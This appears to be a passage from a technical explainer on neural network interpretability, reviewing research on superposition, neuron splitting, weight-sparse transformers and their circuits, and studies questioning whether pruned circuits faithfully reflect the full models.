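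The AND of every possible pair of n features is one such function. The network computes all the pairs, so it doesn't have to store which ones to compute. If their order doesn't matter either, the counting argument gives no useful bound. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies this task. With one neuron per pair, 10,000 features would need about 50 million neurons and 100 million incoming weights.

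Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron is active whenever at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether two particular features are both present, they average the activations of all neurons connected to both. Features are rare, so the others in each subset are usually absent, and averaging reduces the remaining errors.

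This arrangement can save weights. A neuron with ten inputs helps detect 45 pairs, and using a separate neuron for each pair would take 90 incoming weights instead of ten. The bound n/m ≤ r/d does not apply to these pairs, because it counts only the features arriving on the input lines. The number of pairs a neuron can detect grows with the square of r.

Reading the pairs out again uses up most of the saving. A separate neuron for each pair needs at least three weights, two incoming and one outgoing. Shared neurons with ten inputs each need 2.4 weights per pair if the next layer reads each pair from two neurons, and 3.7 if it reads each from three. Hänni and colleagues use on the order of log⁴ n neurons per pair, so sharing in their construction saves weights only if later layers read few of the pairs individually.

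The savings in neurons are also asymptotic, so they appear only once n is large enough. When every input has its own line, the required width grows as a power of log n. But the power in the proof is eight, and for 10,000 features log⁸ n is about 52 million, slightly more than the number of pairs. The proof then divides this by the square of the permitted error. If the inputs already share units, the required width is about n^(2/3) according to the abstract and √n according to one of the theorems, ignoring logarithmic factors in both cases.

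The suitable way to share neurons depends on how many outputs each input appears in. Adler and Shavit assign every AND its own random set of neurons and send both of its inputs there. This works well if no input appears in more than about n^(1/4) outputs, which is ten when n is 10,000. An input that appears in many more outputs would activate too many neurons, so for such inputs they use a method closer to that of Hänni and colleagues, in which each input has one random set of neurons for all its pairs.

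There is some reason to think that training could find arrangements like these. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents the AND of every pair, so that a suitable weighted sum of its neurons recovers each one. Adler and Shavit cite later work that found their own technique in small networks trained by gradient descent. The random weights in the proof are Gaussian, though, so almost every possible connection is present, unlike in a network that has to choose a few. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of dividing a fixed number of weights among more neurons. They interpret the earlier theoretical work as showing that features often compete for connections as well as for neurons.

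## What happens when the same number of weights is spread over more neurons?

Dividing a fixed number of weights among more neurons can make a network more accurate, especially if it starts with very few neurons. Kong and colleagues tested this by training a dense network, splitting each of its neurons into several sparser ones, and training it further. They attribute the gain to reduced interference between features, though their experiments don't rule out other explanations.

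### Splitting a neuron

Their central example is a logical formula whose 32 true-or-false variables are divided into eight clauses of four. The formula is true if all four variables in at least one clause are true. Each clause counts as a feature. The dense network has 32 inputs, a hidden layer of eight ReLU neurons and one output, so the hidden layer has 256 incoming weights and eight outgoing ones.

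After training this network, Kong and colleagues replace each neuron with α sub-neurons and divide the original neuron's inputs among them without overlap. With α = 2, there are 16 sub-neurons with 16 incoming weights each, so the total is still 256. Each sub-neuron also gets a copy of the original neuron's bias and outgoing weight. This adds eight outgoing weights, so they delete the smallest weights in the network until the total is back to its original value. They then continue training with the missing connections held at zero.

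The split changes the network's output because ReLU now acts on each sub-neuron separately. Ignoring biases, if a parent neuron receives 3 from one half of its inputs and −2 from the other, its activation is 1, but its two sub-neurons have activations of 3 and 0. Further training has to correct for this.

Kong and colleagues compare two ways of dividing the inputs. Clause splitting keeps the four variables of each clause together on one sub-neuron, while random splitting assigns variables without regard to clauses. Random splitting is closer to real networks, whose features are unknown.

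### Feature-channel coding

The reason for dividing a neuron's inputs comes from feature-channel coding, a theory proposed in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025). In this theory, a network computes a feature on a set of neurons, called the feature's code, and every input the feature depends on connects to that same set. The codes of different features can overlap, but not too much. Adler and Shavit had already used this method to compute ANDs.

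Adler and colleagues found codes like these in networks trained by gradient descent. One network, with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, learned a formula with eight clauses of two variables each. The variables x₃ and x₁₁, which form a clause, both had positive weights to the same six neurons. In contrast, x₃ and x₄ belong to different clauses and shared only two of these neurons, so together they produced a much weaker signal. Other neurons had negative outgoing weights and tended to respond when only one variable of a clause was true, so they lowered the output when the formula was likely to be false.

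One neuron in this network responded to four clauses, although there were enough neurons for every clause to have two of its own. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because overlapping codes far outnumber separate ones, so gradient descent is more likely to find them. Like incidental polysemanticity, this would explain why neurons are shared even when they aren't scarce.

They also estimated how many codes fit into a network. In their networks for four-variable clauses, about half of the hidden neurons had positive outgoing weights, and about half of those neurons' incoming weights were positive. A layer with j neurons and ℓ inputs therefore has about jℓ/4 positive weights available for codes. Each clause uses four of these weights on every neuron in its code, so k clauses leave room for about jℓ/(16k) neurons per code. With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, that is two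 neurons per code. The trained networks began to make errors at about this point, where the number of clauses also reached the number of neurons. The networks' neurons were polysemantic, but Adler and colleagues note that the networks did not really achieve superposition.

Each variable belongs to only one clause, so two clauses on the same neuron reach it through different connections. We can therefore split the neuron by moving one clause's connections to a new neuron, which separates the two clauses and keeps each intact. If a variable belonged to both clauses, a single weight could serve both, and no division of the weights would separate them cleanly.

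### How far should collisions fall?

Kong and colleagues say that a neuron covers a clause if it has connections from all k of the clause's variables. A collision occurs when one neuron covers two clauses. In a dense network with r neurons and C clauses, every neuron covers every clause, so there are r × C(C − 1)/2 collisions. With eight neurons and eight clauses, there are 224 collisions.

After random splitting, there are αr neurons, each connected to a fraction 1/α of the variables. A neuron covers two particular clauses only if it has all 2k of their variables, which happens with probability of about (1/α)²ᵏ. Since there are α times as many neurons, the number of collisions changes by a factor of

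α × α^(−2k) = α^(−(2k−1))

For α = 2 and k = 4, this is 2⁻⁷, or 1/128, so the 224 collisions should fall to fewer than two. The approximation assumes many variables. With only 32, a neuron that has 16 of them is less likely to have all eight required variables, so the exact reduction factor is larger, about 409.

Part of this reduction comes from a loss of coverage. A sub-neuron keeps all four variables of a given clause with probability about 1/16. There are twice as many neurons as before, so the average number that cover a clause falls by a factor of eight, from eight to about one. The remaining factor of 16 arises because a neuron that covers one clause is unlikely to cover another as well.

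Kong and colleagues show that every clause probably remains covered if r is greater than α^(k−1) ln(C/ε), where ε is the acceptable chance of losing at least one clause. For eight clauses and a 5% chance, that requires about 41 neurons before splitting, but their example has eight. By the exact calculation, random splitting should leave about three of the eight clauses without a neuron that has all four variables.

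### Results on logical formulas

Half of the examples satisfy the formula, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The dense network reached 78.7%. With α = 2, random splitting raised this to 88.7% and clause splitting to 99.4%.

The number of possible collisions does not explain this order. Clause splitting divides eight complete clauses between two siblings, which leaves at least 96 possible collisions across the network, while random splitting leaves fewer than one on average. But clause splitting also keeps every clause covered by eight neurons, so accuracy seems to depend on keeping each feature's connections together as well as on separating different features.

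These are counts of possible collisions, and a trained neuron may hardly use some of its connections. Kong and colleagues also examined the trained weights and found clear codes for only four of the eight clauses in the dense network, but for all eight after clause splitting. After random splitting, many codes were divided between sibling neurons. In an analysis they describe as preliminary, they traced which connections contribute when each clause is satisfied. Clause-split networks generally had a smaller share of connections used by two or more clauses, although the difference was not large in every configuration.

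The dense network made errors even though it had enough neurons to solve the task perfectly. It could have used one neuron per clause, each with four incoming weights and one outgoing weight, for a total of 40 of its 264 weights, but training did not find this solution. In this example, splitting seems to have made a good solution easier to find, which fits the explanation from chance better than the one from scarcity.

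Neurons become scarcer as the number of clauses increases. Kong and colleagues kept the original network at eight neurons and varied the number of clauses. The gain in accuracy from spreading the weights over more neurons grew at first, then levelled off or declined beyond about 16 clauses. With the number of clauses fixed at eight, the gain shrank as the original network became wider.

### Capacity and overlap

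Kong and colleagues also measured feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies. Dividing their totals by the number of clauses gives the following averages for networks that started with eight neurons.

| Clauses | Dense | Clause splitting | Random splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

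The first row is another case where clauses share dimensions without needing to, since three clauses have an average capacity of only 0.63 in a layer with eight dimensions. The last row may help explain why accuracy plateaus. Splitting still roughly doubles the capacity per clause there, but only to about half a dimension.

With eight clauses, the two kinds of splitting gave almost the same capacity, but clause splitting was consistently more accurate on these tasks. Capacity measures how much clauses overlap, and it can be high even if the variables of a clause are on different neurons.

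The average cosine similarity between neurons' weight vectors, where 0 means they are at right angles, fell from 0.29 in the dense network to 0.15 with clause splitting and 0.17 with random splitting. Much of this drop follows directly from removing connections. If each neuron is split in two at random, sub-neurons from different parents share only a quarter of the inputs, which reduces their similarity by about half before any further training. Sub-neurons from the same parent (siblings) share no inputs. Capacity also rises partly because of the split itself, since clauses assigned to different siblings no longer overlap in the parent neuron.

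Across original networks of different widths, larger gains in accuracy accompanied larger improvements in both measures. Kong and colleagues take this as support for the interference explanation. But splitting changes accuracy, capacity and similarity together, so the correlation does not show that reduced overlap caused the gain in accuracy.

### Results on images

Kong and colleagues then applied the procedure to image classifiers. The classifiers for CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet, each with 100 classes, received embeddings from CLIP, a pretrained model that turns each image into a list of numbers. The classifier for FashionMNIST, which has ten classes of clothing, received raw pixels.

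These tasks have no known clauses to split by, so the researchers instead grouped inputs by how much their weights overlapped in the dense network, and kept each group together. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Neurons before splitting | Dense | Grouped splitting | Random splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 3 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
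| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 32.7 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 69.7 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 3 | 38.5 | 59.5 | 60.3 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 16 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 89.2 |

The gains are large in the narrowest networks and almost disappear in the wider ones. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet task, a five-layer network improved from 13.0% to 13.9% with six neurons per layer, and from 46.9% to 47.0% with 16.

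Narrow networks might simply be easier to improve, so Kong and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes. With ten neurons, random splitting added 0.8 percentage points for 40 classes and 5.9 points for 100. This supports their view that the benefit depends on how many features compete for each neuron, although the number of classes only roughly indicates the number of features.

Grouping the inputs worked no better than dividing them at random. Kong and colleagues think their method probably failed to find the real features. Perhaps no grouping would work well, because one coordinate of a CLIP embedding may carry several features, just as one variable can belong to two clauses.

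Better optimization may account for some of the gains. In one experiment, the researchers trained a convolutional network together with an eight-neuron classifier on CIFAR-100 images. The dense version scored 1.0%, no better than guessing. It had learned nothing, which is a more basic problem than interference between features. Random splitting raised the score to 14.9% and grouped splitting to 42.3%.

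### Are fewer collisions the reason?

Random splitting works without any information about the features, so a network can benefit from more, sparser neurons even if nobody knows which connections belong together. Kong and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from reducing collisions and less from assigning features precisely.

To test this, they trained networks with the same number of sub-neurons and weights, but let siblings share inputs. The results below are for CIFAR-100 with CLIP embeddings.

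| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Siblings may share inputs | Siblings share no inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 |

Kong and colleagues infer that keeping the siblings' inputs separate matters and that extra width alone is not enough. That holds for the wider networks, where only separate inputs improve on the dense network, and by less than one point. But in the narrowest networks, where splitting helps most, siblings with shared inputs provide nearly all of the benefit.

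The collision calculation predicts no difference between the two versions. Each sub-neuron has a random selection of inputs in both, so the expected number of collisions is the same. The derivation by Kong and colleagues even assumes that sub-neurons can share inputs. A simpler explanation for the difference is that random selection with overlap loses information. With two sub-neurons per parent, about a quarter of the parent's inputs reach neither.

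Another control used DropConnect, which removes a different random set of weights at each training step and restores them all for testing. It scored 54.9% with eight neurons, below the dense network's 57.8%, so randomly removing weights during training is not enough to produce the gain.

*Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari, 2020), an earlier study, also found that wider networks can be more accurate without having more weights. The study chose connections at random before training and never changed them. With 3,970 weights, a network that classifies handwritten digits did best when it was 16 or 32 times wider than the dense version. Widening helped even in linear networks, so Golubeva and colleagues argue that the extra capacity of a wider ReLU network cannot be the whole explanation. A gain in accuracy from width is thus weak evidence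 that individual neurons have become less polysemantic.

Which connections remain after pruning may affect a network's internal structure more than its accuracy. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trained small networks to draw a picture from pixel coordinates and then removed most of the weights. They scored each network by the share of remaining weights that they could change slightly without making the picture unrecognizable to a vision-language model. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored 0. Networks pruned by removing neurons that duplicated others scored between 0.05 and 0.86 with the same number of weights, depending on the picture and the optimizer. The score measures robustness, which is only indirectly related to polysemanticity.

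### Width and sparsity change together

With a fixed total number of weights, doubling the number of neurons halves the average number of connections per neuron. Kong and colleagues' experiments therefore cannot show whether the benefit comes from more neurons or from fewer inputs per neuron.

Golubeva and colleagues separated the effects of width and sparsity on accuracy by also training wide networks with all their connections. On ImageNet, a dense classifier of width 64 with 11.7 million weights reached 68.0% accuracy. Widening it to 181 while keeping the number of weights the same raised accuracy to 70.7%, and a dense network of that width, with 90.7 million weights, reached 70.9%. Most of the improvement came from width, and sparsity mainly kept the number of weights down. They did not measure polysemanticity, so the comparison doesn't show whether the dense and sparse networks separated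 features equally well.

Kong and colleagues describe their method as a proof of concept and leave transformer-scale models to future work. They split no transformers, and their largest gains come from networks with fewer than ten hidden neurons per layer. Gao and colleagues widened transformers while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, but they imposed the sparsity during training instead of splitting the neurons of a trained network.

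## What did training transformers with sparse weights produce?

Gao and colleagues produced transformers that perform simple tasks using far fewer connections than dense models, with circuits about 16 times smaller. They could explain parts of three circuits unit by unit. This is fairly good evidence that sparse weights make a model less likely to spread a feature over many units, but weaker evidence that each unit carries only one feature.

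### Training with few connections

The models closely follow GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have eight layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context of 256 tokens. At each training step, the standard AdamW optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. The procedure then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The limit also applies to biases and token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network.

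The optimizer computes updates for every weight, including those set to zero, so a removed weight returns if a later update makes it larger than one of the weights that were kept.

The limit applies to each matrix as a whole, so some neurons can keep many connections while others keep few. The earlier counting bound, n/m ≤ r/d, still holds if r is the average number of incoming weights per neuron.

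Training began with a dense network, and L0 fell steadily to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Gao and colleagues also raised the learning rate in proportion to 1/√L0 as L0 fell, and found that reducing L0 gradually brought no benefit without this increase.

Several other choices distinguish these models from an ordinary transformer.

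| Choice | How it works | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse activations | At each stage of a layer, only the largest quarter of the values stay nonzero | Some activation sparsity helped, but too much made the trade-off between capability and circuit size worse |
| Small attention heads | Most models have 16 channels per head | Heads seemed more monosemantic, though the evidence is anecdotal |
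| Normalization without centring | The network rescales the residual stream but does not subtract its average | A channel at zero stays at zero |
| Dense bigram table | A table gives a score for every possible pair of neighbouring tokens | The sparse weights do not have to memorize common pairs |
| Simple data | Part of the training text is deliberately repetitive Python | Circuits might be easier to see in small models |

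The bigram table is a large exception to the sparsity. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries, while the sparsest models in the scaling comparison have only 0.9 million nonzero weights. But the table is easy to interpret, since each entry concerns one pair of tokens.

GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base, two larger OpenAI models, generated the training data. It consists of 10 billion tokens of especially simple code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python. Gao and colleagues did not test how much the simpler code affected the results.

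They also question the minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron or attention channel. It raises the loss, and they suspect it keeps some neurons alive that the network doesn't need. Such neurons could make a random sample of units look less monosemantic than the units the network relies on.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one task, it must close a string with the same type of quote that opened it. In another, it must choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable's name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in what determines the answer.

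To find the units that a task needs, the researchers attached a mask to each unit. A unit works normally unless its mask is off, which fixes its activation at its average over the training data. Each mask has the same setting for every prompt and token. An optimizer adjusts the masks to reduce a weighted sum of the task loss and the number of units left on. Because an on-or-off mask has no useful gradient, the optimizer uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

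The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. Guessing between two answers would give a loss of 0.69. They ran 256 searches for each combination of model and task to find good settings. They also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's output scores because its probabilities were often poorly calibrated, but they were unsure whether this step was justified in general.

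Replacing deleted units with their averages is a stricter test than activation patching, a common alternative that takes the replacement values from the other prompt in the pair. Both prompts in a set-or-string pair use the same variable name, so patching would hardly change the activations of the units that carry the name, and those units would seem unnecessary. An average over all the training data erases the name, so the circuit has to include those units. Gao and colleagues found that patching made small circuits easier to get but that the results were unsatisfying.

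They call the units in a circuit nodes and the nonzero weights between them edges. A residual channel counts as a separate node each time a layer reads from it or writes to it. The simplest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads from one channel and writes to one channel, therefore has three nodes and two edges. A circuit's size is its number of edges.

### Circuits about 16 times smaller

Gao and colleagues mainly compared a sparse model with a dense model that had the same pretraining loss, so the two predicted Python code about equally well. Otherwise, the sparse model's circuits might have been smaller only because it had learned cruder methods. They varied the target loss and measured the size of the smallest circuit they could find in each model, averaged over the tasks. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's.

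In the reverse test, ablating only the units in a circuit made the model much worse at the task. The circuits are therefore necessary as well as sufficient for the tasks, at least under this kind of ablation.

Most of the circuits are still too large to read at a glance. Gao and colleagues compared sparse models of different sizes and found that average circuit size ranged from roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better. Training on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

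The researchers chose three tasks whose circuits seemed simple and spent about a day interpreting each circuit by hand. This included removing units that remained after the search but had almost no effect. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### Closing a string

The clearest circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in four steps:

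1. The embedding of the opening token puts single quotes on one residual channel and double quotes on another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels and write to two more. One of the new channels, the quote detector, is positive for either type of quote. The other, the quote-type classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.
3. A later attention head finds the opening quote and copies its type to the last token. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and the best matches determine which values it copies. Here, the key comes from the quote detector and the value comes from the quote-type classifier.
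4. The head writes the result to a fifth residual channel. A positive value leads the model to predict a double quote, and a negative value leads it to predict a single quote.

Six of the nine edges are in the MLP. The other three carry the key, the value and the output of the attention head. The query is practically constant, so it needs no incoming edge. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query at one value across all the training data, which raised the loss by 0.000026 per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

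In the second step, the circuit converts one channel for each type of quote into one channel for their sum and another for their difference. Apart from scale, this is the 45-degree rotation described earlier, so it involves no superposition. The rotation is useful here because the attention head uses the quote's location and its type separately. So the natural choice of features can depend on how the next layer uses them.

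Across the training data, the fifth channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues call it surprisingly monosemantic, although they picked it as an especially clean example. The channel has one meaning if "quote type" is a single feature, but if the two kinds of string count as separate features, it has two meanings, in the same arrangement as the two-feature network with W = (1, −1).

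This circuit may not be typical of the method. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, a guide to the released code, it comes from an older model with 118 million parameters, trained slightly differently. The two neurons and two attention channels at its centre have 41 connections, and the circuit uses only nine of them.

### Counting brackets

The second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket, for a flat list such as `[5, 3`, or two, for a nested list such as `[[5, 3`. Gao and colleagues say they are "reasonably confident" in their explanation of this circuit and "confident" in their explanation of the string circuit.

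The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and an attention head in layer 2 sums them to form an open-bracket detector. This head's query is close to zero, so the head attends equally to every token and averages the detector over the context. It writes the result to a residual channel that represents nesting depth. A second attention head, in layer 4, compares the depth with a threshold and writes a positive value only for nested lists. The model then predicts two closing brackets.

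An average is an unreliable way to count. A nested list with two opening brackets among 40 tokens has the same average, 0.05 per token, as a flat list with one opening bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues used this weakness to predict two failures of the full, unpruned model.

The first prediction was that an unmatched bracket earlier in the file would raise the average. Putting one in a code comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. The second was that a long nested list would dilute the average. As lists grew longer, the nesting-depth channel weakened and the model began to close nested lists with only one bracket. The point at which it failed closely tracked the channel's activation. A later version of the paper adds that long lists also cause errors in dense models of similar ability.

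These predictions are stronger evidence than the circuit's small size because they are about how the full model handles inputs that the researchers did not use to find the circuit. But they don't show that the units are monosemantic. The nesting-depth channel takes a different level for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list, so someone who knew only whether it was active would miss part of its meaning.

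The published diagram, with seven nodes and four edges, is also a simplification. Layer 3 also writes to the nesting-depth channel, apparently to amplify it. Gao and colleagues removed this contribution and increased the one from layer 2 to compensate. They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition, because it treats several units as one. To check for this, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution entirely, so they concluded that layer 3 was mostly redundant.

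### Tracking a variable's type

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. When the program defines the variable, for example with `current = set()`, an attention head in layer 4 copies the variable's name onto the `set()` token. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 uses it to find that token and copies the type to the current position. The model can then predict `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

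This circuit uses seven attention channels across the two heads. Gao and colleagues offer it as a partial explanation and say it doesn't separate completely into units they can interpret individually. It comes from the same model as the bracket circuit. The published version of that model, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, has about 0.4 billion parameters, including those that are zero.

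### Activations become more concentrated

The circuits cover only a few tasks, but Gao and colleagues also measured activations across the whole residual stream. These became more concentrated as the weights became sparser, meaning that most channels stay near zero most of the time and occasionally take large values. Residual channels are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers measured concentration with kurtosis, which is also high for rare features.

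They measured the kurtosis of the final residual stream in models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights and 7.4 million to 1.9 billion total parameters. Kurtosis rose when they reduced the number of nonzero weights and when they made the model larger. If the chart uses natural logarithms, the averages range from about 9 to 70, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

This result fits the expectation that sparse weights make features less likely to spread over many channels. The earlier formula, k = 1/p, gives a kurtosis of 100 for a channel devoted to one feature that is present 1% of the time. If the network rotates 16 such features evenly across 16 channels, the kurtosis of each channel falls to about 9, because every channel mixes all 16 features.

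But kurtosis is much less sensitive to several features sharing a channel. If five independent features are each present 0.2% of the time and share one channel with equal strength, the channel is active about 1% of the time. Its kurtosis is about 102, almost the same as if it carried one feature present 1% of the time. Higher kurtosis therefore suggests features are less spread out or channels are active less often, but it doesn't show that each channel has only one meaning.

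### What does circuit size measure?

Circuit size measures how many connections a model needs for one task when most of its other units are fixed at their average values. Reading a feature spread over many units takes more connections, so a small circuit suggests that the features it uses are concentrated in fairly few units.

Part of the 16-fold difference comes from how the researchers count edges. If ten residual channels and ten neurons remain in a dense circuit, all 100 weights from the channels to the neurons count as edges. A sparse circuit with the same 20 units might have only 20 edges, even if every unit is just as polysemantic. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to follow, but their number does not measure how many meanings each unit has.

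Rotation could also account for some of the difference in circuit size. When k features are rotated together across k channels, reading them takes k times as many weights, so rotation across 16 channels would be enough to make a dense circuit 16 times larger without any superposition. The difference probably has several causes, and measuring circuit size does not show how much each contributes.

The most important limitation is that each circuit covers only one narrow task. Suppose a neuron responds to opening quotes and to the word `while` at the start of a line. The prompts for the string task contain opening quotes but need not contain any `while` loops, so the neuron's response to `while` might never appear. The neuron would count as one node in the string circuit and perhaps one in another circuit for loops. Both circuits could be small even though they share a polysemantic neuron.

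The follow-up *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* examines individual weights across all the training data, because earlier work found that the same component can have different functions on different inputs. Another follow-up, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but questions whether the pruned circuits reflect what the full models do.

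Another measure of interpretability changed in the opposite direction from circuit size. Gao and colleagues restricted every unit in a circuit to two values and measured how much the task loss increased. With the total number of parameters fixed, this restriction generally increased the loss more in models with sparser weights, although the results were very noisy. Units in sparser models may therefore carry more information in the strength of their activations, as the nesting-depth channel does.

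Gao and colleagues don't claim that their circuits are free of polysemantic units. Especially in more complex tasks, they found concepts spread across several units that also take part in other tasks, though to a much lesser extent than in dense models.

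## Do the small circuits show what the units really do?

The small circuits don't always show what the units really do. Pruning can find a small circuit that performs a task differently from the full model, and a unit can respond to different things once the units around it are removed. Jacob Drori demonstrated both problems in February 2026 in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, after reproducing most of the basic result of Gao and colleagues. His findings concern how researchers extract circuits, so they don't establish how well sparse training separates features.

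### Repeating the experiment

Drori trained two-layer transformers on simple English stories. One was dense, with 128 residual channels and 1.4 million weights. Three were sparse, with 1,024 to 4,096 channels and 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. Drori then pruned the models on three tasks, using nearly the same algorithm as Gao and colleagues.

| Task | Example prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
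| "He" or "she" | when leo ran to the beach, | he |
| "Him" or "her" | when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him |
| Question mark or full stop | why do you want that key | ? |

On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at a given loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

Drori measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. This partly answers the objection that sparse circuits have fewer edges only because every unit has fewer connections. But the models had different numbers of nonzero weights, so the comparison is rougher than the original.

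The circuits also looked interpretable. In one circuit for choosing "him" or "her", an attention head attends to the start of the prompt, where the first name appears, and copies that name's gender to the last token.

### Solving a nonsense task

Drori next changed the "he" or "she" task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

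The full model presumably has no circuit for this task, but a search has many possible circuits to choose from. If a model has 10,000 nodes, there are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 of them, so specifying one choice takes about 290 bits. The prompts use only ten names, so assigning each name to one of two words takes just ten bits, although the circuit must also make those words more likely than the rest of the vocabulary.

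Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, ran a similar test on vision transformers, which classify images. The circuits had to give images of one class the label of an unrelated class. In a dense model, they did this with 92.9% accuracy on new images, compared with 52.5% when the labels were random. In both experiments, the circuits probably used distinctions that the model already makes, between male and female names or between kinds of image, and attached them to the wrong output.

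Zhang also found that circuits trained on the correct labels could outperform their model. In a network with 90% of its weights removed, they separated a class from the rest with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the full network. Because a circuit that outperforms its model does not describe it accurately, Zhang trained circuits to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes.

### Missing attention and changed roles

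In one of Drori's circuits for "he" or "she", all the information passes through a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains none of the head's query or key channels, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value channels are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so the average over all tokens mostly reflects the name. The circuit therefore omits how the full model finds the name. Average ablation would not have prevented this, since giving every token the same average key also makes attention uniform.

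Units can also take on new roles after pruning. In one circuit for "him" or "her", an output channel of an attention layer is positive at the last token only if the first name is female, and it makes "him" less likely. Judged from the pruned model alone, the channel looks like a detector for the first name's gender. But in the full model, its activation at the last token does not depend on the first name, so it cannot have that role there. Drori found a similar problem with a channel that distinguishes questions from statements only after pruning.

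Another unit is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one, and stays close to zero on all other words in both. Drori does not identify the cause, but removing one of two inputs would produce this pattern.

| Word | Input active on all names | Input active on female names | Full model | After pruning removes the input for all names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
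| Male name | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Female name | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Any other word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the unit's remaining weight is unchanged, but its apparent meaning changes from "male name" to "female name".

### Different seeds, different circuits

When Drori pruned for "him" or "her", each prompt contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", matching the first name gives "him", while choosing the opposite gender to the second gives "her".

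The full model, with 3,072 channels, was correct on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mainly use the first name. Drori pruned the model 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct answer a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they used only the second name.

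The rule based on the second name may still be a real part of the model. A model that combined both rules but gave more weight to the first name would do slightly worse on same-gender prompts, as this one does. Either rule alone is enough for the prompts used in pruning, so the pruning loss cannot show which one matters more in the full model.

Zhang found that repeated searches may choose different units even when they produce circuits of similar size. Two searches that used the same image order produced circuits of similar size, but only 65% of the nodes in either circuit were in both. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that measured overlap also depends on how circuits are compared. They trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to predict steps in short logical proofs. Circuits from a dense model and from one with 75%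 of its weights at zero seemed to use largely the same attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

### Normalization amplifies what is left

Part of the problem comes from normalization, in which a transformer divides its residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Pruning removes most of what the units contribute to the stream, so the stream shrinks and normalization scales up what remains.

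Suppose 100 units each add 0.05 in the direction that favours the correct answer, for a total of 5, and the residual stream has size 10. Normalization divides the total by this size, giving a signal of 0.5. If pruning keeps only ten of these units, their total is 0.5. But if the stream also shrinks to size 1, the normalized signal is still 0.5, so the ten units appear to have the same effect as all 100.

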